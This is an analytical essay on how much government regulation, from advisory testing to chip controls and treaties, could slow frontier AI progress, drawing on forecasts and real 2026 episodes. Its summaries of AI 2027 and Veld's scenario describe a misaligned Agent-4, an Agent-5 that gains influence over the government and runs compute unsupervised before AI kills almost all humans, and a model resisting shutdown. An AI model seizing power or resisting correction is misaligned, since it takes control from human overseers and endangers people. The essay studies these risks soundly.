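# Government regulation as a brake on AI progress: what scenarios, models and real episodes show

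## How a regulator could slow a frontier AI lab

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have begun to test their models, to require reports about them and, occasionally, to order one off the market. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop tools for "pacing", which means deliberately controlling when labs develop AI above a given capability. How much does government action slow frontier AI, and how much does that depend on whether the government can compel a lab or only advise it?

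A government testing institute is an advisory body, which can test, report and recommend but cannot compel. If it publishes a report that a new model's safeguards are weak, the lab may fix the fault and some customers may hesitate, but the model can still go on sale on the planned day. A government order is a binding intervention, which a lab must obey under threat of penalty, seizure or closure, and its effect is more abrupt. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 three days after release, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described at the time in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

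People often confuse two kinds of delay. A release delay is how much later a finished model reaches the public than it otherwise would have. A capability delay is how much later anyone, inside or outside a lab, first reaches a given level of AI capability than they otherwise would have. The Fable 5 order took a product away from its customers. Whether such an order also delays the next model depends on the stage of development at which it takes effect.

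### From chips to release

A lab needs compute, meaning chips and the time to run them, to train models, run experiments and serve customers. These uses compete for the same chips, so a limit on chip purchases affects all of them, though slowly, because the chips the lab already owns keep running. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a lab that had grown with the industry and then could buy no chips for a year would end the year with roughly 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

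Once the chips are in place, researchers run experiments, mostly small training runs to find out which data and methods are worth using in a large one. Little of this work is visible from outside. Next comes pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training the model itself, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across close to the whole internet. A run this large is expensive and hard to hide, which makes it a natural target for regulation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

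That approach is limited because pretraining now accounts for less of a model's ability than it once did. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that when lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share used by later training at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to rise. Later training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to good answers. OpenAI's o1, released shortly after the veto of SB 1047, improved sharply in mathematics and coding because of this method and the extra computing time it spent on each answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A cap on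 pretraining could still slow a lab, but the lab would shift some of its effort to stages the cap does not cover.

Once a model works, a lab can begin internal deployment, which means using the model for its own work, including research on the next model. Public release comes later, sometimes by months. Suppose a lab finishes a model on 1 March and a regulator blocks its public release until 1 June. The release delay is three months, but if the lab's researchers use the model from 1 March to help build its successor, the capability delay may be close to zero.

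The value of that help is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. When the company asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These are stated preferences from a lab's own survey, and the question concerned frontier coding agents in general. The loss would be smaller under a rule that barred only the newest model from internal use, because researchers would still have its predecessor. Still, the answers suggest that a rule on internal deployment would slow a lab's research, while a rule on release alone might not.

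Blocking a release could even speed up work on the next model for a while, because the lab could run experiments on the chips it had set aside to serve customers. To pace AI, IFP proposes that if automated research crosses a danger threshold, policy should encourage labs to move compute and staff from that research to customers, new applications or safety work. By this reasoning, a government that wants to slow capability gains has some reason to want existing models released.

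Holding back a leading lab's model may, however, slow its rivals while the lab itself continues, because rivals learn from released models, sometimes by training their own systems on the outputs (distillation). Users outside the lab also lose a tool they might have used for their own AI research. IFP raises a different concern, that the resulting gap between internal and public models could concentrate economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations, in one company.

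### The ladder of powers

Government powers over a lab range roughly from commenting, the weakest, to controlling chips, the strongest. Governments use the weaker powers more often. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute was among the outside evaluators of Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

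| Power | Present-day example | Step where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which issues guidance and evaluations | None directly |
| Voluntary testing | The UK AI Security Institute | Before release, with the lab's consent |
| Mandatory disclosure | California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Any step the law names |
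| Audit | The EU AI Act, under which the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model | Usually a finished model |
| Fines | The EU AI Act again, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of such models | Whichever step the underlying duty covers |
| Blocking a release | The US order against Claude Fable 5 | Release |
| Blocking training | No clear example in US or EU law | Pretraining and later training |
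| Control of chips | Export controls of the US Bureau of Industry and Security | Every step, for labs abroad |

Measures higher on the ladder compel labs more strongly but do not necessarily delay capabilities more. A lab may pay a fine if it expects to earn more than that by going ahead. An order against a release is far more forceful but affects only the last step of development. Chip controls affect development most deeply, but they constrain the labs that cannot buy chips, and US export controls leave American labs free to buy them at home. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China.

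Much also depends on what brings a lab under a law. SB 1047 used a property of the model, while other laws apply to particular uses, such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to cover any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or compute, mainly because, they argue, models change too quickly for any technical threshold to stay accurate. A law that covers the company can also cause delay before any product exists, because it can impose duties on experiments and internal deployment. Rules on uses take effect only when someone outside the lab uses the model, so they don't directly restrict research.

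### Slower by other routes

Most rules change a lab's speed by affecting its money and attention, rather than by forbidding particular steps. The most obvious route is lost revenue, since a model that is off the market earns nothing and frontier training costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules on users also burden the developer indirectly, because they raise the cost of adopting AI and so deter customers. However, lost sales take time to slow research, and a lab with cash in hand can keep spending through a short interruption.

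Compliance slows a lab more immediately by taking up staff time. Someone has to write the safety plan, answer the auditor and rerun the tests, and in a small field the people who can do this would often otherwise be doing research. Measuring training compute for a legal threshold shows how the work multiplies. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a lab should count the compute that generated its synthetic training data, and whether it should count the compute twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. If labs have a reason to stay just under a threshold, that gives regulators a reason to inspect their training practices, and both sides then spend effort on measuring compute.

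Legal uncertainty can slow a lab before any rule binds it. Two US states with similar laws could answer those questions about compute differently, so that the same model is covered in one state but not the other. A cautious company may wait for clarity or prepare for the stricter reading. Investors face the same uncertainty. The Hindustan Times described Fable 5.2 as arriving shortly before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut. An order like the one in June, issued that close to the debut, could reduce how much the company raises and therefore how much it can spend on chips a year or two later. This is plausible, but it depends on several steps, and competition among investors could prevent several of them.

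Regulation can also speed up AI progress. Hospitals, banks and government departments may buy more AI if they believe that someone competent has checked it, and the extra revenue would pay for more research. Supporters of rules on models make a similar argument, that if the developer carries the burden of compliance, everyone downstream can adopt the technology more freely. IFP goes further and suggests that rapid progress may last only if the risks are controlled, because a serious accident could bring on harsher measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

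A rule with a future starting date can also prompt labs to rush to finish before it. The EU AI Act gave them a reason to do so, since general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 got two extra years to comply. There is little sign that labs rushed out frontier models in response. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists release dates of 5 August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 7 August for GPT-5, both just after the cut-off. A lab rushing to meet it would have tried to release a few days earlier. The Act's duties for these models were fairly light, though, and a ban on training would give labs a much stronger reason to hurry.

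### Measuring a delay

Comparing delays requires a measure of progress. The most convenient is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). A score means nothing on its own, but equal gaps should represent equal gains in ability, so the slope of the best score over time can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

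Since September 2024, the frontier score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to its trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from roughly 8 before. A complete one-month halt would therefore leave the score a little over one point below trend. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. If that relation still holds, a one-month halt would prevent an increase of a sixth to a fifth in the time horizon.

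Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend line for reasoning models. That is 24 points more than GPT-5 scored about fifteen months earlier, or a gain of 19 points a year. At that pace, a one-month delay would mean about 1.6 fewer points. But one record is weak evidence that the trend has steepened. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores as new results come in, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains a change in its statistical method. For now, the trend of 14 to 15 points a year remains the safer basis for estimates.

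A one-month slowdown is too short for Epoch AI's index to detect. The index's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress at the trend rate. New records also arrive unevenly. None was set in the 104 days between o1 in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, although no government order is known to have held a model back during that time. A flat month after a regulator intervenes is therefore probably noise rather than an effect of the intervention.

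A more basic weakness of the index for this purpose is that Epoch AI dates each score by the model's release. A model held back before release enters the record late even if the lab has been using it for months, so a pure release delay can look like a capability delay. The reverse happened with Fable 5, which was withdrawn three days after its original release on 9 June. Its score is still dated 9 June, so the curve doesn't show the withdrawal. A measure taken inside the labs would avoid both errors. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. This measure would miss whatever later training adds, and outsiders would need some way to check the numbers.

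Some researchers doubt that benchmark scores track practical research ability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on benchmarks, including extrapolations from ECI, greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, losing an ECI point reduces practical research ability by less than the conversion to time horizons suggests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, judge that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

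The value of a month may change as AI takes over more of the research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model for forecasting AI timelines, marks this change with a milestone called the Automated Coder, at which AI fully automates software engineering. Takeoff is the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task, though METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, starts takeoff later, at an AI that surpasses human AI researchers. The dates are very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one assumption in the AI Futures Model, about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

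If research does speed up during takeoff, a month's halt then would prevent a gain of far more than one point, and a regulator could have more effect by waiting to use its power than by using it early. IFP cautions that full automation might only keep the present trend going, for example if labs run short of useful data, in which case a month's halt would have about the same effect whenever it happened.

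## Regulators in published scenarios and forecasts

No government has yet halted an AI lab in the middle of a takeoff, so the most detailed accounts of what would follow come from forecasters' narrative scenarios. These are dated stories in which each event has to follow plausibly from the ones before it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. The first ending they finished was a catastrophe. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they added a second branch from roughly the same starting point.

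Writing at this level of detail is a useful test of a policy. An author who has to decide which official signs an order, in which month and under which law, will notice if no such law exists. Daniel Kokotajlo's group calls the exercise "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare, which interviewed him on its podcast. But a scenario can't measure an effect. If a pause in the story delays AI progress by three months, the authors either chose that figure or took it from another estimate. AI 2027 calls much of its content guesswork and says that its authors' uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, before the government in the story does anything drastic.

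### AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional US lab three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and DeepCent, its main Chinese competitor. OpenBrain's models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, do a growing share of its research.

In January 2027, about 50 officials already know the full abilities of Agent-2. They include 15 from the White House and five from the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. In February, OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council and the Department of Defense. It wants good relations with the executive branch, the only branch that could stop it, because Congress and the courts are too slow. Someone in the cabinet mentions nationalisation, but the President only adds security requirements to a defence contract, too late to prevent China from stealing Agent-2.

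By May the President has seen an early version of Agent-3, while America's allies know almost nothing. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's testing institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external only, so the agreement doesn't cover Agent-3, which is used only inside the company.

The government intervenes several times that summer, nearly always to protect secrets. It requires security clearances, restricts OpenBrain's internet connections and wiretaps its employees. The company loses some staff because of the clearance rule, but this hardly matters because AI already does so much of the work. Trailing US labs push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because the company has the President's support.

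The turning point comes in October, after OpenBrain's safety team has found signs that Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 internally. Worried researchers say the whole project now depends on a system nobody can trust. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind.

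The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the Race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the Slowdown ending, so the decision depends on two members' votes.

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes | OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, then shuts it down |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally | OpenBrain has the weaker Safer-1, and the President pools US compute |
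| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials | DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain |
| January 2028 | Agent-5 gains influence over the government | Safer-2 roughly matches the October version of Agent-4 |
| April 2028 | Agent-5 runs OpenBrain's compute almost unsupervised | OpenBrain has superintelligence, called Safer-4 |
| Mid-2030 | AI kills almost all humans | Humans survive, under a committee with great power |

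Kokotajlo and colleagues don't state how much delay the vote causes, but their dates allow a rough estimate. Safer-2 reaches Agent-4's October capability level in January, a delay of about three months. The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario gives the end of 2027 as the default date for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than the best humans in every domain. In the Slowdown ending, AI reaches that level in April 2028, about four months later. The four-month estimate is less certain because the Race ending is vague about when its AI becomes superintelligent and describes it as "wildly superintelligent" only in mid-2028.

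The vote to abandon the best model in the world sets OpenBrain back by a surprisingly short three or four months. Agent-4 speeds up AI research by a factor of 70 and Safer-1 by a factor of 20, so the switch cuts the pace by more than two-thirds. But 20 times the human pace is still fast enough for OpenBrain to recover the lost ground in that time.

The government also helps OpenBrain recover from the slowdown. In November, within weeks of the vote, the President invokes the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the executive compel private companies to serve national needs. He uses it to shut down the AI projects of five trailing US companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 also estimates that American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, reduce DeepCent's pace by about 25%, and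 later by 40%.

### Which steps needed compulsion

Much of what leads to the vote is information that an advisory body could have supplied. In the story, the warnings come from OpenBrain's own safety team and reach the public through a leak. A testing institute with access to internal models and the right to publish could have raised the alarm earlier, perhaps before the company depended on Agent-4 for its research and cybersecurity. OpenBrain's best move after the vote is to bring in several dozen outside researchers to study the model. That also requires no legal power, and a respected adviser might have persuaded the company to do it.

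However, in the story, advice from outside evaluators fails to stop a release. In July, a week before OpenBrain releases a cheaper model called Agent-3-mini, it gives the model to the evaluators. One of them retrains it on data about biological weapons and finds that it could guide amateurs through making one. OpenBrain releases the model anyway. The decision is partly defensible because the model resists misuse as long as it runs on the company's own servers, but the evaluators could not have stopped the launch even if it didn't.

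Ending OpenBrain's internal use of Agent-4 requires more than advice, because the company's leaders expect to lose their lead if they stop. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, both those leaders and the senior defence officials involved also stand to lose a lot of power by slowing down. The Oversight Committee can bind OpenBrain, but its authority comes from an amended contract, not a new law. OpenBrain presumably signs because it wants to stay on good terms with a President who could impose something harsher. The committee is an odd regulator, since executives of the company it regulates are among its voting members. Its powers make a slowdown possible, but it has the same powers and evidence in both endings, so a slowdown also depends on whether its members want one.

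Pooling compute depends more on compulsion, but even here *AI 2027* relies on consent. The trailing companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in return for places in the merged project. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if chief executives resisted, using the Defense Production Act this way would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also names the Act as a possible legal route to a single project under direct government control. No court has tested the Act on anything of this size.

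### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the Slowdown ending was not a recommendation. They published a recommendation in July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It describes "Plan A", under which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

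Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the plan works. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some of the new scenario's text. In the scenario, a series of alarming models in the late 2020s convinces the US government that it has no control while the race continues, so it offers China joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it shares the fears and partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

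The plan starts with control of chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers and can send inspectors to check. The governments trace existing chips through sales records and through the electricity that big data centres use. By the plan's estimate, this would find 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is running. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

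Training stops while the two sides negotiate. According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, each country declares its compute, and the worldwide pause on new training runs probably relies on equipment that can verify that chips are only running existing models. When training resumes, frontier companies have to publish their algorithms. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, list this transparency among four principles of the plan, along with a ban on rapid intelligence explosions, in which automated AI research makes AI better at AI research and progress accelerates out of control.

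From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans. They set very large numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, if the systems are trustworthy, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and work on superintelligence begins soon after.

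This plan almost entirely causes capability delay, because companies don't train models above the ceiling at all. There is little or no release delay, since models below the ceiling are available to everyone in the world. An order against a finished product does the opposite, delaying release rather than capability.

Nearly every step also needs binding power. A lab would not volunteer to move its chips into buildings that Chinese inspectors can enter, or to stop training while a rival continued. Companies would also have to be ordered to publish their algorithms, because they compete on that research. Advisory bodies would still have plenty of work, because somebody has to judge whether a model is under the ceiling and whether the ceiling can safely rise, and each government would comply only as long as it believed the auditors' reports about the other.

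The ten-year figure is a target, not an estimate of what a known policy would achieve. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for choosing a decade or two. Treaties break down over time. Russia stopped participating in New START, the last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its compute could reach a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let anyone with university-scale hardware train a dangerous model, and inspectors could then no longer enforce a limit. Alexander also says that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover in 2040 only for the sake of the narrative. He thinks that if the AIs advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

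The AI Futures Project also sketched alternatives in less detail, including a Plan B and a stricter Plan S, and left their endings open. In the discussion under the project's announcement, one participant describes Plan S as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. Another favours either Plan S or a variant called "Plan A*", which would restrict the supply of compute heavily enough to slow progress in algorithms without stopping it, and thinks the variant might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. In the same discussion, one author calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. None of these figures comes with a calculation, and the longer ones depend on an agreement lasting longer than Alexander expects. A stricter limit also raises the reward for cheating, because a hidden project gains a larger advantage when everyone else has less compute.

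### Doubts about Plan A

Politics is the most common objection to *AI 2040*, and its authors largely concede it. Axios lists a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety, and tension with China. Kokotajlo told Axios it was still worth recommending the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario assumes America acts wisely, while other countries behave as they realistically would. The scenario therefore examines whether China would sign the deal and whether it could cheat, but not whether a US president would propose it, which may be the least likely step. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *AI 2040* thought much of the text too "out there" to persuade policymakers.

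Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, an old and simple idea with added implementation details. This counts in the plan's favour, because arms control has sometimes worked between governments that distrusted each other. But past treaties mostly limited weapons that states owned, whereas Plan A would limit the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies, which could lobby against it every year for a decade.

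Other critics doubt that controlling chips would be enough. One commenter under the announcement argues that researchers who can publish freely will probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wants governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish, as the US has done for military radar and nuclear weapons. Someone points out in reply that Plan A does try to slow work on algorithms. Another commenter estimates that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale compute, so limits on chips would hold back most of it. If the first commenter is right, the plan's delay could be much shorter than ten years.

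As a remedy, he suggests that Chinese officials and researchers work in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant points out that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it secretly on hidden chips. The deal would survive only if both governments feared misalignment enough to refrain even when nobody could catch them.

Some Astral Codex Ten readers suggested that AI's self-improvement might stall by itself. One wanted the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* to say more about that case. Another objected that slowing progress would then deprive the world of useful innovations for no reason. A stall would also shorten the delay caused by the treaty. The ten-year figure assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. If it would have taken until 2038 anyway, the same treaty with the same end date would delay it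 by two years. The day after the scenario came out, the AI Futures Project published a list of open research questions and wrote that it still has "tons of uncertainty" about AI's future and the best strategy.

### Scenarios with a weaker or more eager state

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (Veld, 2026) gives OpenBrain two strong US competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind at the start of 2027. In AI 2027, by contrast, a government that controls one company controls the frontier. In Veld's scenario, an oversight committee attached to one company, like the one in AI 2027, could delay the frontier by about a month before a competitor reached the same level. A longer delay would require the government to bind all three labs at once.

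Veld also changes the assumption that OpenBrain can shut down Agent-4 without a struggle, as it does in the Slowdown ending. He thinks a model so capable and so misaligned might resist. Regulators who issue a binding order normally assume that the company can carry it out. If the company has lost control of its model, the threat of a penalty can't make it comply, and an order that would have worked a few months earlier may fail.

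A government might also intervene to speed up AI progress. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers a US government that merges frontier development into one project under its direct control. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can do mentally. The paper cites a 2024 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Such a government would have more power over labs than any regulator and would use it to reach AGI sooner, at least until something alarmed it. The pooling of compute in AI 2027 is a milder version of the same policy.

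Some official and think-tank scenarios are meant to help policymakers plan. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* offers a range of futures against which policymakers can "stress-test" their policies, and warns that AI's acceleration of its own research could outstrip human oversight. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has a similar purpose, and states that it is not government policy. A minister can use such scenarios to ask whether a licensing law would still make sense if progress slowed or sped up. They are less useful for estimating how much the law itself would slow progress, because they largely take the speed of AI progress as given.

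### Regulation in timeline forecasts

A story about powerful AI needs a government in it, because readers would otherwise wonder why nobody reacted, but a timeline forecast, which attaches a date or a probability to a milestone, can leave the government out. The AI Futures Project openly assumes, for its median dates of 2026, that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The dates therefore show when a milestone like the Automated Coder could arrive if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

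Other forecasters are less explicit. AI Impacts asks the machine-learning researchers it surveys to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. It is unclear whether a treaty like Plan A would count, so two researchers with the same views about technology and politics could give dates ten years apart, depending on how they read the instruction.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, does not ask forecasters to assume any particular policy. Its best-known question on the subject asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A forecaster has to combine the technical difficulty, the chance of a ban and the chance of a treaty in a single date, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed. Because the question requires a public announcement, the date also includes any release delay, as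 the dates in Epoch AI's index do.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts and practised forecasters in which year AGI will arrive, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. A 20-year moratorium would push their median date back. But the condition excludes any scenario in which a moratorium prevents AGI for the rest of the century, so the possibility of such a moratorium affects only the separate probability that AGI arrives before 2100.

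Few forecasts are explicitly conditional on regulation. AI 2040 comes close. It gives a date of 2030 for a world without a deal and 2040 for a world with one, although the second date is the plan's goal rather than a forecast. The AI Futures Project went further in August 2026, when it modelled the delay that particular pacing rules would cause.

If the AI Futures Project is right that two governments could delay superintelligence by ten years, then its median dates leave out a possible ten-year delay. A reader who treats such a median as a prediction, for instance to plan a career or a budget, may be badly misled. The problem gets worse as governments become more active, because AI then progresses "as fast as technically feasible" in fewer of the likely futures.

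Forecasters who leave policy out can answer that the omission matters only in proportion to how likely a slowdown is, so they lose little accuracy if they expect governments to do little. A 10% chance of a deal that adds ten years would move the average arrival date by one year, and the median by somewhat less. A 50% chance would move the average by five years.

Technical disagreements can also affect forecasts more than the political one. One assumption in the AI Futures Model, which METR singled out, moves the forecast date of the Automated Coder by 21 years, twice the shift Plan A is meant to achieve. It is therefore hard to say with any confidence that regulation is the largest factor.

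Another reason to keep policy separate is that measuring how much a rule delayed AI requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. A forecast that already includes expected regulation can't provide that estimate. Forecasts can also change the policy they predict. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios. If a frightening forecast helps bring about a slowdown, its dates will be wrong even if its reasoning was sound. When a forecast states the policy conditions it assumes, readers can tell whether it missed because policy changed or because the reasoning was faulty.

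These replies justify publishing dates that assume no slowdown, but they don't justify presenting those dates as the expected ones. Forecasters could mostly fix this by also giving the probability of a deliberate slowdown and a guess at its length.

### AI 2027's government against the real one

Most of the government action in AI 2027 takes place in 2027, so by late 2026 the scenario can be only partly checked. In it, the executive branch acts while Congress lags behind, and so far that looks right. Transformer reported in *Government control of AI has begun* that in spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its model Mythos any further, seemingly out of concern about cyber misuse and about whether the company had enough compute to serve the government too. In early May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee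 the testing of powerful models before deployment (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The order against Claude Fable 5 came in June. Congress had produced proposals, such as the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led federal framework for frontier AI.

The secrecy in the story also has a real counterpart. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that White House officials would not publish a framework for evaluating models, though they had reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it. Critics of the framework fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start, whereas in AI 2027 the trailing labs want it to slow the leader down.

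AI 2027 did worse on timing and on the kind of intervention. Its government first gets a say over the use of a particular model in October 2027, sixteen months after the real order against Fable 5. The fictional officials let Agent-3-mini go on sale despite the evaluators' findings and later worry about what OpenBrain does internally, whereas the real government first acted against a model already on sale. Astral Codex Ten, whose author co-wrote AI 2027, credits the scenario with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". That is generous, because the scenario predicted a struggle between Washington and a leading lab over a dangerous model, but not an order to withdraw one from sale.

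In reality, during a contract dispute with Anthropic early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. He wanted access to the company's technology, not to pool the country's compute. Pooling would also be harder to arrange than AI 2027 assumed. As Veld observed, several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so the government would first have to choose which one should receive the others' chips.

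## How much delay a binding rule causes in quantitative models

In a quantitative model, the length of a slowdown follows from assumptions about what research needs and how fast it goes, whereas a scenario writer chooses it directly. A reader can therefore change one of the model's assumptions and see how much the delay changes. Published models give delays from a few months to several years for rules that sound about equally strict. Most of this variation comes from the assumed importance of chips compared with AI that helps build its own successor, and from what a lab may do once a rule expires.

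### Slower growth in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what happens to AI progress if a lab's compute grows more slowly than it has so far. They measure progress by METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which follows in four steps:

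1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by *e*%, whether it comes from more chips or better algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and new ideas get harder to find. A lab therefore has to keep increasing its experimental compute just to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. Once this process settles down, algorithmic efficiency grows at *r* times the growth rate of experimental compute.
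3. Training compute and experimental compute both grow in step with the lab's total research compute, at a rate *g*. The time horizon then grows at *e* × (*g* + *r* × *g*), or *e* × (1 + *r*) × *g*.
4. The horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that *e* was constant too. If it stays constant, the growth of the horizon is a fixed multiple of *g*.

Whitfill and colleagues put *e* at about 0.45 and cite an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI, so the multiple is roughly 0.9. As an illustration (the arithmetic is not theirs), a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year would double its time horizon about every seven months. At half that growth rate, compute would double each year and the horizon would take about 14 months to double. Every milestone would then take twice as long to reach, so the delay would equal the original wait. A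 limit on compute growth therefore delays distant milestones by many more months than near ones.

A test of the fourth step compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so on logarithmic scales the time horizon should rise with compute in a straight line, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounts for 90.6% of the variation across all 30 data points when each combination of family and benchmark has its own starting level. The Llama models were all trained on the same text, so their ratio of data to model size varied. Correcting for this raises the figure to 94.9%.

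This evidence is decent, but the sample is small. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores, and they say METR measured the Llama horizons directly but less carefully than usual. The line also levels off a little for the largest models. If that bend is real, each further gain needs more compute than the last, and delays get longer. In the version of their model that includes the bend, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

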